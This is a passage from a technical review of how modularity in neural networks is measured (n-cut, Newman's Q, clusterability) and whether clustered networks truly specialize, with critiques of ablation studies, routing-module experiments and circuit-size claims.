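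Dividing by volume stops a network from getting a low n-cut by cutting off single neurons, but it can still get one by cutting off pairs. Suppose two neurons share a link of 0.5, and their links to all other neurons total only 0.001. The pair's volume is 1.001, and about 0.1% of that comes from links outside the pair. Eleven such pairs and one cluster containing all the other neurons make 12 clusters with an n-cut of about 0.01. In an MLP with 1,818 neurons, 22 neurons would determine the score, and the other 1,796 could be completely entangled.

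*Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (2018) traces this problem to "dangling sets", groups of points connected to the rest of a graph by only one link. They arise by chance in sparse, noisy graphs. For a set of g points, that link accounts for only about 1/(2g) of the set's volume, so spectral clustering tends to cut the set off and return very unbalanced clusters.

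The remedy is to add a small weight between every pair of neurons before clustering. If the added weights raise each neuron's degree by 1, the isolated pair's leak rises from 0.1% to about 67%. The leak of a cluster with half the network's neurons and an average degree of 10 rises only from 10% to about 14%.

Fixing equal cluster sizes in advance rules out tiny clusters, but nearly all the weight can still collect in one cluster. Methods that learn the cluster assignments use balance terms to avoid tiny clusters.

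### Uneven weights

An L1 penalty leaves a network with many weights near zero and a few large ones. Among Filan and colleagues' pruned MLPs on MNIST, those trained with L1 had an average n-cut of 10.06, while copies with shuffled weights averaged 2.72. This means a link from a neuron had an 84% chance of leaving that neuron's cluster in the trained networks, but only a 23% chance in the copies. The shuffled graphs probably split into fragments because a few large weights scattered at random often share no neurons. In a working network, the large weights must form continuous paths from the inputs to the outputs, which keeps the graph connected.

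In this case the n-cut itself is high, so nobody would mistake the network for a modular one. The pruned VGG networks that Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are more deceptive:

| Regularizer | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks better than all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 4.70 | 0.74 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 8.70 | 1.73 | 0 of 5 |
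| Dropout and L2 | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

The L1 networks have the lowest n-cut in the table, which indicates the most clustering. Randomly shuffling their weights reduces the n-cut to a sixth of that value, so training arranged the weights in a way that connects the clusters.

Networks trained with L1 can pass the shuffle test. Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers. All the polynomials are sums of the same nine simple terms, so a network can compute the terms separately and combine them at the end. All five networks trained with L1 and pruning passed, with an n-cut of 6.67 against 8.47 for their shuffled copies.

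A network can also pass the test without having useful clusters. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with L2 had an n-cut of 8.05, far below the 10.25 of their copies. After pruning, the n-cut was 10.75, and none of the five networks passed. Pruning removes the smallest weights, so the earlier clusters may have been groups of channels that contributed little. But training continued during pruning, so this isn't certain.

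Uneven weights are less of a problem for C when the clusters are preset. A shuffled weight of any size lands inside a cluster with probability 1/k, so the average C of the shuffled copies stays at 1/k.

### Mixing in the unpenalized matrices

A penalty on one matrix doesn't prevent the others from mixing information between clusters. For example, one can add a layer with an identity weight matrix to any trained ReLU network, so that each new neuron copies one old neuron. The old activations are never negative, so they pass through the new ReLU unchanged, and the network gives the same outputs. The new matrix has a C of 1 for any number of clusters, as long as each neuron is in the same cluster as its copy, even though the network's original weights haven't changed.

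Training can reach a similar solution without adding a layer by making the penalized matrix do very little. The network then effectively has one fewer layer, which may hardly matter on an easy task.

A network can satisfy the penalty without becoming modular if the penalty covers only some of its weights. In Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, it seems to cover a single 64 × 64 matrix, judging by their count of 1,024 penalized connections. (With four clusters, 1,024 is the number of weights inside the clusters, not between them, so they probably gave the wrong number.) The unpenalized matrix before it holds 262,144 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters and can give every cluster information from the whole image. For GPT-2 small, one of their training plots covers a penalty on only the matrices that lead into the MLPs, so the matrices that lead out of them can still mix information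 from different clusters.

Mixing can also move from one matrix to the next when neurons are always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such neurons can exchange parts of their weights without changing the network's outputs on the training data. Suppose x₁ and neuron A are in one cluster, and x₂ and neuron B are in another. Before the ReLU, A computes 2x₁ − x₂ and B computes −x₁ + 2x₂, so C is 0.8. If A and B are always active on the same inputs, 2A + B and A + 2B can replace them. These equal 3x₁ and 3x₂, so C rises to 1. But a later neuron that used only A must now recover it from both new neurons, with weights of 2/3 and −1/3, so the mixing has moved to the outgoing matrix. Filan and colleagues' norm reset doesn't prevent this, since it acts on each neuron separately.

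The remedy is to penalize every weight matrix and align the clusters from layer to layer, though alignment is especially difficult in a transformer's residual stream. Even then, some mixing may remain because the task requires it. Soligo and colleagues penalized all the layers of the network that chose their agents' moves. In two of three environments, a strong enough penalty made the modules completely independent. In the third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys, and at every penalty strength both modules kept using the input that identified it. One module controlled horizontal movement and the other vertical movement, and both needed this input, so separating them completely would have made the task impossible.

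### Redundant copies

A network can have perfectly separate clusters that all do the same job. Suppose each of four clusters contains a small digit classifier that reads the whole image, and the output layer averages their scores. No weight between hidden layers connects two different clusters, so C is 1 in every matrix between those layers. Yet each cluster recognizes all ten digits, so deleting one would remove no particular ability.

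*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) describes networks deliberately built this way. They use group convolutions, and each group holds a separate member of an ensemble, a set of models that all make predictions for the same task.

A clustering penalty could produce similar redundancy by accident, because wide networks already tend towards it. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) studied the last hidden layer of several convolutional networks. When this layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. The number of groups grew in proportion to the width. Redundant neurons appeared only in networks that were trained with regularization and made no errors on the training data.

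*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports how accurately a wide network classifies images using only a random subset of neurons from its last hidden layer. Above a minimum size, the subset performs about as well as a complete network of the same width. The tests used an MLP on a version of MNIST and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with last hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 neurons.

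Such a network could satisfy the penalty with little loss of accuracy by putting one redundant group in each cluster. If the groups' errors are independent, averaging four of them also halves the noise. C, the n-cut and Q don't discourage this, because none of them depends on what the neurons compute. Methods with labels avoid the problem by giving each cluster different outputs or different training examples. Without labels, one could add a term that penalizes similar activations in different clusters.

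### Misleading values of Q

Newman's Q also has a resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrate in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five points, all linked to each other, and a single link connects it to each neighbouring group. Treating the 30 groups as separate clusters, the obvious choice, gives a Q of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes Q would return the wrong clusters.

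This happens because Q compares the number of links between two clusters with the number expected by chance, which falls as the graph grows. Each group in the ring has a volume of 22, and the total volume is 660, so the expected number of links between two groups is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. A single link exceeds this, so merging the groups raises Q. Groups with this few outside connections have this problem when they have fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the graph.

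By the same calculation, merging two clusters in a weight graph raises Q if the share of the first cluster's link weight that goes to the second is larger than the second's share of the network's total volume. If a small circuit contains 1% of that volume, Q rises when the circuit is merged with any cluster that sends it more than 1% of its link weight. Q is therefore a poor tool for finding small circuits in large networks.

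A small change to the links can also change which clusters maximize Q. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives an example in which one stray link makes two separate groups merge. The value of Q is much more stable, since removing a share s of the links changes it by less than 2s.

Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each cluster for smaller ones. Another option is to replace the chance baseline with a constant, as the Constant Potts Model does. According to *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023), this model meets a formal definition of being free of the resolution limit, and modularity doesn't. But the definition is weak, because a method that returned each connected component of a graph as a cluster would also meet it, even though it would put the whole ring in one cluster.

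The second weakness is that random graphs can have a high Q. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider a graph of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked. A randomly chosen seventh of the points has about 8 internal links. But there are so many ways to divide the graph that one can typically find seven groups with about 36 internal links each, which gives a Q of about 0.49 even though the graph has no real communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy note that people usually take a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules.

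McDiarmid and Skerman report a proof that the highest Q of a large random graph is almost always below 3.06/√d, where d is the average number of links per point. A hidden neuron in Filan and colleagues' MLPs has 512 links, which gives a limit of 0.14. Pruning 90% of them raises the limit to 0.43, so pruning could raise Q considerably even if it removed weights at random.

The baseline must be even higher for layered networks. Separating early layers from late ones always gives a low n-cut, and it also gives a fairly high Q (0.3 with five matrices of equal total weight). Shuffling the weights within each layer preserves this effect, so shuffled copies of the network are a better baseline than a formula for random graphs.

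Each copy also needs a new search for its best clusters. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing a division found by an algorithm with a random division is likely to give a false positive, because the expected Q of a random division is below zero. Filan and colleagues cluster every copy again. Golechha and colleagues instead compare the C of the clusters they find in ordinary networks with 1/k, the average for random clusters. By a rough calculation, a search can find two clusters with a C close to 0.6 even in a 64 × 64 matrix of random weights. If their CIFAR-10 score of 0.6 comes from a matrix of that size, it may not reflect any structure. The effect is much smaller in large matrices, so it doesn't explain the similar score for Pythia-70m.

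### Checks for false modularity

Soligo and colleagues use two measures that detect some of these problems. One, isolation, is the weight inside a module divided by all the weight that touches it, averaged over the modules. They compute it across all layers, so it includes mixing between modules in any weight matrix.

Their other measure compares the clusters found from the weights with clusters found from the activations. They calculate how strongly each pair of neurons' activations correlate, cluster the neurons by these correlations, and measure how well the two clusterings agree using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect its correlations. Redundant copies should score poorly, because matching neurons in different copies have correlated activations and so end up in the same activation cluster.

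Soligo and colleagues found this second measure less reliable when the penalty was weak. Their algorithm also merges modules to maximize the sum of the two measures, so a high score on the final modules isn't independent evidence.

The table lists a check for each false solution and whether the shuffle test would expose it.

| False solution | Does the shuffle test expose it? | Better check |
|---|---|---|
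| Rescaled neurons | Usually not | Give all hidden neurons the same incoming norm, then measure again |
| Tiny clusters | Not reliably | Report the size and volume of every cluster |
| Uneven weights | Yes | None needed |
| Mixing in unpenalized matrices | No | Include every matrix, or measure how inputs to one cluster affect the outputs of another |
| Redundant copies | No | Compare activations across clusters, and switch clusters off one at a time |
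| High Q by chance | Yes, if every copy is clustered again | None needed |
| Small clusters merged by Q | No | Search for clusters inside each cluster |

The norm reset should come before the shuffle test. Suppose rescaling has made one neuron dominate a 64 × 64 matrix with four clusters, and 90% of that neuron's squared weight comes from its own cluster. The matrix's C is then about 0.9. Shuffling scatters the neuron's large weights over the whole matrix, so the shuffled copies have an average C of 0.25. The matrix would easily pass the test even if the other 63 neurons had no cluster structure.

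## Whether the clusters take on different functions

A network can have well-separated clusters that all perform the same function, so measuring its weights isn't enough to show that the clusters have different functions. To check, researchers usually switch off parts of the network and record which abilities get worse.

### Two ablation tests

Golechha and colleagues use two tests, both of which set the activations of some neurons to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The first switches off every cluster except one. If the network still recognizes trucks, for example, the remaining cluster is sufficient for recognizing them. The second switches off only one cluster, which is necessary for recognizing trucks if the network can no longer do so without it.

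Suppose four clusters divide the last hidden layer of a classifier without biases. The score for each class is then the sum of the four clusters' contributions. If there is only one rival class, the network is right whenever the correct class has a positive lead over the rival:

| Pattern | Contributions to the lead | Total lead | Sufficient clusters | Necessary clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 6, −1, −1, −1 | 3 | First | First |
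| Redundant copies | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | All | None |
| Two allies, two opponents | 3, 3, −2, −2 | 2 | First and second | First and second |

In the last row, two clusters are each both necessary and sufficient, so a cluster can pass both tests without being the only one that supports an ability. With several rival classes, a cluster can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, one cluster might separate cars from trucks and another separate cars from cats, so the network recognizes cars only when both are on.

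Accuracy on a single class can be misleading. If a network answers "ship" for every image after three clusters are switched off, its accuracy on ships is 100%, even though the remaining cluster can't distinguish ships from anything else. Ruling this out also requires measuring how often the network answers "ship" for other images. Setting activations to zero can itself cause this bias, because the next layer never received such inputs during training.

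Both tests therefore need a control. Removing a quarter of a layer's neurons will hurt performance on some classes more than others in almost any network, so the damage from removing a cluster means little without a comparison to the damage from removing arbitrary groups of the same size.

### Clusters in ordinary networks

Hod and colleagues included such a control in 2021. They used spectral clustering to find clusters in ordinary image classifiers, divided each cluster by layer, and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. For every group, they measured how much accuracy fell when they removed it, and the range of that drop across classes. For example, if removing a group lowers accuracy by 40 points on 3s and only 5 on 7s, the range is 35 points.

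More of the clusters were important than expected. In MLPs trained on MNIST, removing a cluster found in the weight graph lowered accuracy by roughly a quarter more, on average, than removing a random group of neurons. The loss was also spread more evenly across classes, with a range about half as large as for random groups. The clearest exception was a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, where more clusters than expected had an unusually wide range, although its clusters were still less class-specific on average than random groups.

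Hod and colleagues generated images that activated a whole cluster as strongly as possible. A single image could usually activate a cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, so the neurons in a cluster seemed to respond to related visual features, but those features didn't correspond to classes.

Lange et al. also grouped neurons by function instead of by weight. Clusters based on what neurons respond to agreed poorly with clusters based on how neurons affect the output, so whether a cluster is specialized can depend on which of the two one measures.

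### The reversal on CIFAR-10

Golechha and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that networks trained with a clusterability penalty learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 classes.

In the February 2025 paper's small CIFAR-10 classifier with four clusters, the first cluster was sufficient for classifying ships, the second was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, and the fourth was both for deer. The ship cluster also helped with airplanes and birds, and Golechha and colleagues suggested that it might respond to pointed front ends. They also found near-complete circuits for individual digits on MNIST.

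The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was above 95% for every class. A network this small would normally do much worse on new photographs, so these accuracies were probably measured on training images. In that case, the tests show which clusters the network uses to classify images it was trained on, and it may have memorized some of their labels.

The February paper compared the effects of ablating different clusters within the penalized network, but not with the effects of ablating arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues added this control in July 2025, the same month they withdrew the 2024 preprint, and found that arbitrary groups in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also specialized in particular classes. The revised paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustered models are no more specialized than ordinary ones.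 The new title omits the earlier claim that modular training aids interpretability, although the paper still reports smaller circuits.

The result is easy to explain with the scores in the first table. Each group of neurons in an ordinary network contributes more to some classes than to others, if only by chance. Four groups and ten classes give 40 combinations, so a few are likely to stand out, and without a control the groups involved look like specialists.

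### Language models

The February paper applied the first test to GPT-2 small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with and without the penalty, counting only predictions that the complete model got right. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the penalized model needed just one or two of its four clusters for most predictions, while the ordinary model needed three or four for many of them.

Their appendix, however, describes a different count. For each prediction, they turned on only one cluster at a time and counted how many of the four failed to give the right answer. A count of 1 means that three clusters each gave the right answer alone, and a count of 4 means that none did, but not that the model needed all four together.

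At least one cluster alone was enough for about 70% of predictions in the ordinary model and about 99% in the penalized one. But the penalized model also had more predictions that three of the four clusters could each make alone. This is closer to redundancy than to specialization, because none of the three is a specialist in a prediction that the other two can also make.

The main text of the July version no longer presents the figure as evidence that the clusters specialize, but the appendix still interprets it that way.

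The figure may also be weaker evidence about the clusters than either interpretation assumes. The penalty creates clusters only in the MLP layers, so switching them off leaves the attention layers and the residual stream intact. A model can predict many common words from these alone. Switching off all four clusters and counting how many predictions are still correct would be a useful extra control.

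The July version also covers Pythia, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and a roughly billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma family. The researchers tested Gemma on chemistry questions about topics such as naming organic compounds, oxidation states and reaction rates, and grouped the questions by meaning at two levels of detail. Again, they did not find that clustering made models more specialized by task.

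### Routing each image to one module

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun published a direct comparison of the clusterability penalty and Sparse Competitive Modules, a method that rewards division of labour. Sparse Competitive Modules divides a layer into modules and lets only one of them process each image, with no penalty on weights.

For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the layer's activations and take the norm of each module's share, which Rossigneux and Haroun call its energy.
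2. Turn the energies into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Keep the module with the highest energy and set all the others to zero.
4. Pass the result to the next layer.

The training loss is the task loss plus 0.1 times a routing loss. The routing loss uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is the average entropy of the probabilities for single images minus the entropy of their average over a batch. The loss is therefore low when each image clearly favours one module and different images favour different modules. With two images and two modules, it works out like this:

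| Probabilities for image 1 | Probabilities for image 2 | Average entropy per image | Entropy of the average | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The second row shows the failure the batch term is meant to prevent. A module that starts out slightly more active receives more images, so it gets more training and becomes more active still. Without the batch term, it could end up processing every image and leave most of the layer unused.

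The routing loss does not use the class labels. Only the task loss does, and its gradient reaches only the selected module. This distinguishes the method from gradient routing, in which people decide beforehand which data should train which part of the network.

In the main version, the modules can also differ in size. Each neuron has a position on a ring and belongs mostly to the nearest module. The network learns the width of each module, but the total width is fixed, so one module can grow only if others shrink.

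Rossigneux and Haroun trained the same network in three ways on ImageNet-100. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and the main comparison uses four modules in the second fully connected layer. They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. This is zero if the module gives no information about the class, and its maximum with four modules is ln 4, or about 1.39. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100.

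| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Mutual information | Share of maximum | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 3% | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.67% | 0.049 | 4% | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Routing | 57.84% | 0.649 | 47% | 48.94% | 0.493 |

Mutual information can be expressed as a number of candidate classes. At first, an image is equally likely to belong to any of 100 classes. Knowing which module was most active narrows this to the equivalent of about 52 classes in the routed network, 95 in the clustered one and 96 in the ordinary one.

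The routed modules also grouped related classes. Two classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. These groupings remained fairly consistent when Rossigneux and Haroun trained new networks with more modules. Of the class pairs that shared one of four modules, 28% still shared a module when there were eight, compared with 14% for random assignments. For the clustered networks, the figure was 22%, slightly below the 24% expected by chance.

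Routing reduced accuracy slightly less than clustering did in the main comparison, but the difference of 0.17 points is smaller than the variation between runs. With eight and sixteen modules, the clustered networks were about a point more accurate than the routed ones. Rossigneux and Haroun's claim that the clusterability penalty damages accuracy therefore applies about equally to their own routing method.

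### Does the comparison favour routing?

The measure of specialization is close to what the routing loss optimizes. The routing loss is the negative of an estimate of the mutual information between images and modules, while the evaluation measures the mutual information between classes and modules. A network could lower the routing loss by sorting images by brightness, which would reveal little about their class, so the semantic groups are a real finding. But only the routed network was trained to make its most active module informative.

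In the other two networks, which module is most active is partly arbitrary. One can rescale ReLU neurons without changing a network's outputs, and so make any module the most active one for practically every image. The mutual information would then fall to about zero, even though no module's function had changed.

One of Rossigneux and Haroun's controls also shows that mutual information doesn't establish whether a module can work alone. They trained a network with the routing loss but kept all modules active. Its energies still carried information about classes, but accuracy fell when they ran only the most active module during testing, because the modules had come to rely on one another.

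Modules can also depend on the others being switched off. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched on all modules in networks trained with routing in the second layer, accuracy fell from 58.06% to 53.54%. With routing in both the second and third layers, it fell from 59.42% to 36.24%. The modules interfere with one another when they run together because the only thing separating them is the rule that one runs at a time.

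An ablation test gives a rather different ranking. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most active for the largest number of its images. They then removed each module in turn and compared how much accuracy fell on its own classes with how much it fell on all others. The gap is large if a module matters mainly for its own classes.

| Training | Hidden layer | Drop on own classes (points) | Drop on other classes (points) | Gap (points) | Classes owned by the four modules |
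|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 39, 38, 15, 8 |
| Clusterability penalty | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 69, 16, 12, 3 |
| Routing | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 28, 25, 24, 23 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 45, 34, 11, 10 |
| Clusterability penalty | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 86, 8, 4, 2 |
| Routing | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 28, 25, 24, 23 |

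In the second layer, the clustered network has by far the largest gap, and the routed network's gap barely differs from the ordinary network's. The routed network has the largest gap only in the third layer. The clustered network's gap is about twice the ordinary network's in both layers, which suggests that the penalty did increase specialization, contrary to Golechha and colleagues' revised conclusion.

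Rossigneux and Haroun object that the clustered network divides the classes very unevenly. In the third layer, one module owns 86 of the 100 classes, so the division isn't very useful. Small sets of classes can also inflate the gap, because a module that owns only two or three classes probably owns those that activate it most unusually. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the clustered module that owns 69 classes still has a gap of 14.13 points, which is larger than the gaps of three of the four routed modules in the same layer.

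Ownership has the same weakness as mutual information, since rescaling a module changes which classes it owns without changing what the network does. A fairer test would ignore activity and measure which module's removal most reduces performance on each class. The experiment also needs repeating, because all these ablation figures come from a single training run of each network. Rossigneux and Haroun don't say whether an image in the routed network goes to another module when its usual one is missing. If it does, that module could partly make up for the loss and reduce the gap.

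The experiment gives clear evidence that routing produces a balanced and recognizable division of classes. The evidence that the clusterability penalty fails to do so is weaker, because the penalized network does badly on the measure least suited to evaluating it. The routing result holds up in larger architectures. In a ResNet-18, the routed network had a mutual information of 1.065 and an accuracy of 76.88%, compared with an accuracy of 76.12% without routing.

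### How much separation specialization needs

The clusterability penalty leaves some weight between clusters, and even a little may be enough to keep them from specializing. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* by setting the number of connections directly.

The network has two modules of 25 neurons. Each module is fully connected internally and receives its own MNIST digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. The task is almost ideal for a division of labour, because an efficient solution is for each module to recognize its own digit and pass on to the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

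A fraction p of the possible connections between the modules is present. For every n² connections inside a module there are pn² leading to the other one, so the share of connections inside modules is 1/(1 + p). Subtracting the one half expected by chance gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when p is 1 and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

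- They trained a small extra network to read each digit from one module's activity.
- They trained a single extra network to read the digits from both modules together, then removed one module and measured the loss of accuracy.
- They checked whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

In each case, a module's specialization is the difference between its scores for the two digits, after correcting each for the score expected if the module had no link to that digit. Suppose the extra network identifies a module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Chance accuracy is 10%, so the corrected scores are 0.94 and 0.5, and the module's specialization is 0.44.

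Specialization was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and rose steeply as Q approached 0.5. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, gave more exact thresholds. On two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules were present. The third measure, which looked for the weights needed to recognize each digit, began to rise at a lower Q but didn't increase substantially until Q reached about 0.4.

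By this standard, the clusterability penalty may not separate clusters enough. In the fine-tuned Pythia-70m with two clusters, an estimated 12% of the absolute weight still connected one cluster to the other. That corresponds to a Q of about 0.38, or 0.48 if measured by squared weight. Béna and Goodman's thresholds don't transfer exactly, because they counted connections instead of measuring their size, and small weights can carry less information than large ones. Still, a clusterability score near 1 may overstate how separate the clusters are.

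Specialization depended on more than separation. It increased when the modules had fewer neurons, when the two inputs were less predictable from each other, and when the two modules received letters from different sets. If both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when a module was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

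This fits Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier well. Each of its four clusters can receive information from the whole image and has 16 neurons, which is probably enough to distinguish ten classes at least roughly. There is therefore little need to divide the classes among the clusters. A stronger test of the clusterability penalty would use clusters too small to solve the whole task, or give each cluster a different part of the input.

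Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single example. When Béna and Goodman let densely connected modules communicate only from a certain step, specialization dropped as soon as communication began. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules tended to specialize in it. A test run only at the final step could therefore miss an earlier division of labour.

The networks in this experiment are tiny, and larger ones may be more likely to specialize. But the experiment clearly shows that separate structure is not enough to make modules specialize, since they often failed to do so on a task designed to make it easy.

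### Penalizing shared information instead of weights

If separate weights don't reliably lead to separate functions, researchers can try penalizing overlap in function directly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) does this with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, feeding the activations from each step into the next.

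The researchers divided each network's neurons into two equal groups and penalized the mutual information between the groups' activations. To estimate the mutual information, they trained a second neural network to distinguish pairs of group states taken from the same moment from shuffled pairs, which is easier when the groups share more information. They alternated between training the two networks, with 20 steps for the estimator for every step of the main network.

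In one task, networks had to remember two independent bits that brief signals could switch on or off. Tomoda and colleagues measured functional separation by computing Q from the correlations between neurons, and structural separation by computing Q from the recurrent weights. With the penalty, functional Q averaged 0.299 and structural Q averaged 0.114 over 20 runs. Without it, functional Q was about −0.02. All networks learned the task, with or without the penalty.

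In the other task, the network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. Functional Q reached 0.375 and structural Q 0.088. Without the penalty, structural Q was about zero. In both tasks, functional separation appeared early in training and structural separation followed more slowly.

The structural separation depended on an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights. Without it, structural Q in the second task fell to 0.013, while functional Q stayed at 0.380. Probably the information penalty makes many of the weights between the groups unnecessary, and the L2 penalty then shrinks them. So a penalty on function can produce some structural separation, but the two groups can do different jobs even when their weights remain almost completely mixed.

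Even in the successful networks, the groups were far from separate. A structural Q of 0.114 means that only about 61% of the recurrent weight was inside the groups, compared with 50% by chance. Editing or deleting one group would probably affect the other, so this method does not replace a clustering penalty for studying the groups in isolation.

The network could also lower the penalty on shared information without dividing the task between the groups. In half of the runs on the memory task, structural Q stayed below 0.1. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues show, one group did nearly all the work while the other produced mostly noise. Two groups share little information if one of them carries none about the task. Training may therefore also need to require that every group be used, as the batch term in Rossigneux and Haroun's routing loss does.

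### Did the tests look for the wrong functions?

Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have tested for specialization at the wrong granularity. A cluster might specialize in something broader or narrower than a class. For example, a cluster that detects wheels would help the network recognize both cars and trucks, and removing it might only slightly lower the accuracy on either. A test based on class labels would then show a weak and scattered effect, even though the cluster had a clear function.

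Clusters may specialize at a level other than individual classes. Hod and colleagues found clusters that responded to common visual features but were rarely specific to a class, and the routed modules on ImageNet-100 divided the images into broader categories than the labels. Neither result shows that the clusterability penalty itself causes this specialization. Hod and colleagues' clusters came from networks trained without the penalty, and the routed modules were trained with a loss that rewarded using different modules for different images.

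The chemistry experiment tests the idea more directly by grouping questions at two levels of detail, and it found no clear advantage for clustered models. This result isn't conclusive, because the useful division might be by grammar or type of calculation instead of by topic. But someone can always propose another division after a negative result. To make the explanation testable, researchers could use one set of inputs to find what each cluster affects most, then check on new inputs whether removing the cluster has the predicted effect. They should run the same test on arbitrary groups in an ordinary network, because those will also seem specialized if one searches long enough.

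A simpler explanation is that the penalty doesn't favor dividing the work, since redundant clusters satisfy it as well as specialized ones do. Routing and the information penalty both reward differences in activity, and both produced them. Béna and Goodman's smallest modules were trained with neither reward, but they couldn't solve the task without dividing the work.

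## Circuit size, accuracy and expressiveness after clustering

Golechha and colleagues report that a clustered network needs fewer weights for each task, and they kept this result when they withdrew their claim about specialization. Needing fewer weights could make the network easier to study even if its clusters don't specialize.

### Effective circuit size

The effective circuit size for a class is the share of a network's parameters that remains after pruning the ones it doesn't need to recognize that class. Golechha and colleagues identify the unneeded weights by repeatedly removing weights and checking the loss and accuracy. This takes many test runs, so they measured effective circuit size only for their small image classifiers.

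| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters in the ordinary network's circuits, average of ten classes | 61.25% | 37.5% |
| Range across classes | 33% to 90% | 8% to 68% |
| Average reduction from clustering | 37% | 26% |
| Size of the circuits, as a share of the network | under about 1% | under about 3.5% |

The clustered network had the smaller circuit for all twenty classes. This is weaker evidence than twenty separate comparisons would be, because the study appears to compare only one pair of networks per dataset, and one unusual training run could shift all ten of a dataset's classes together. The percentages for individual CIFAR-10 classes are also rough. They all match ratios of small whole numbers (90% is 19 to 10, and 85.7% is 13 to 7), so they were probably calculated from heavily rounded circuit sizes.

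### Did the penalty just delete part of the circuit?

The penalty pushes cross-cluster weights towards zero, so pruning can remove them with almost no effect on the network. Circuits might therefore be smaller only because the penalty had already done some of the pruning. Golechha and colleagues reply that the penalty affects too few weights to explain the difference in size. They count 1,024 cross-cluster links in a CIFAR-10 network of 271,424 parameters, or 0.38%.

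But 1,024 is the number of weights inside the clusters. The 3,072 cross-cluster weights in the 64 × 64 matrix make up 1.13% of the network. (The layer sizes in the paper add up to only 267,312 parameters. The missing 4,112 would be exactly enough for another 64 × 64 matrix and 16 biases. If the penalty covered that matrix too, the share would be 2.3%.)

The corrected share is still small, but the reply fails because the cross-cluster weights should be compared with the circuits, not the whole network. A circuit with under 1% of the parameters has at most about 2,700 weights, fewer than the 3,072 that the penalty suppresses. If an ordinary circuit contains 0.65% of the network and a clustered one 0.40%, they have about 1,760 and 1,090 weights, so the ordinary circuit is 62.5% larger, which is a typical difference. Cross-cluster weights would account for that whole difference if the ordinary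 circuit used 22% of the cross-cluster positions.

This is plausible because the large matrix that reads the image holds 97% of the network's parameters, and pruning must have removed nearly all of it to get below 1%. Everything the network uses must still pass through the small 64 × 64 matrix, so much of the remaining circuit may be there. Counting each circuit's weights layer by layer would show whether it is.

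A circuit with fewer weights is easier to read, whatever made it smaller, but its smaller size doesn't show that the network has reorganized its computation.

### Fewer weights or fewer neurons?

Results for pruned networks show that counting weights can be misleading. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs, and then trained the pruned networks further to recover accuracy. Zhang measured modularity as the n-cut of shuffled copies of the network minus the n-cut of the network. The circuits' nodes include MLP neurons, coordinates of the residual stream and parts of attention heads.

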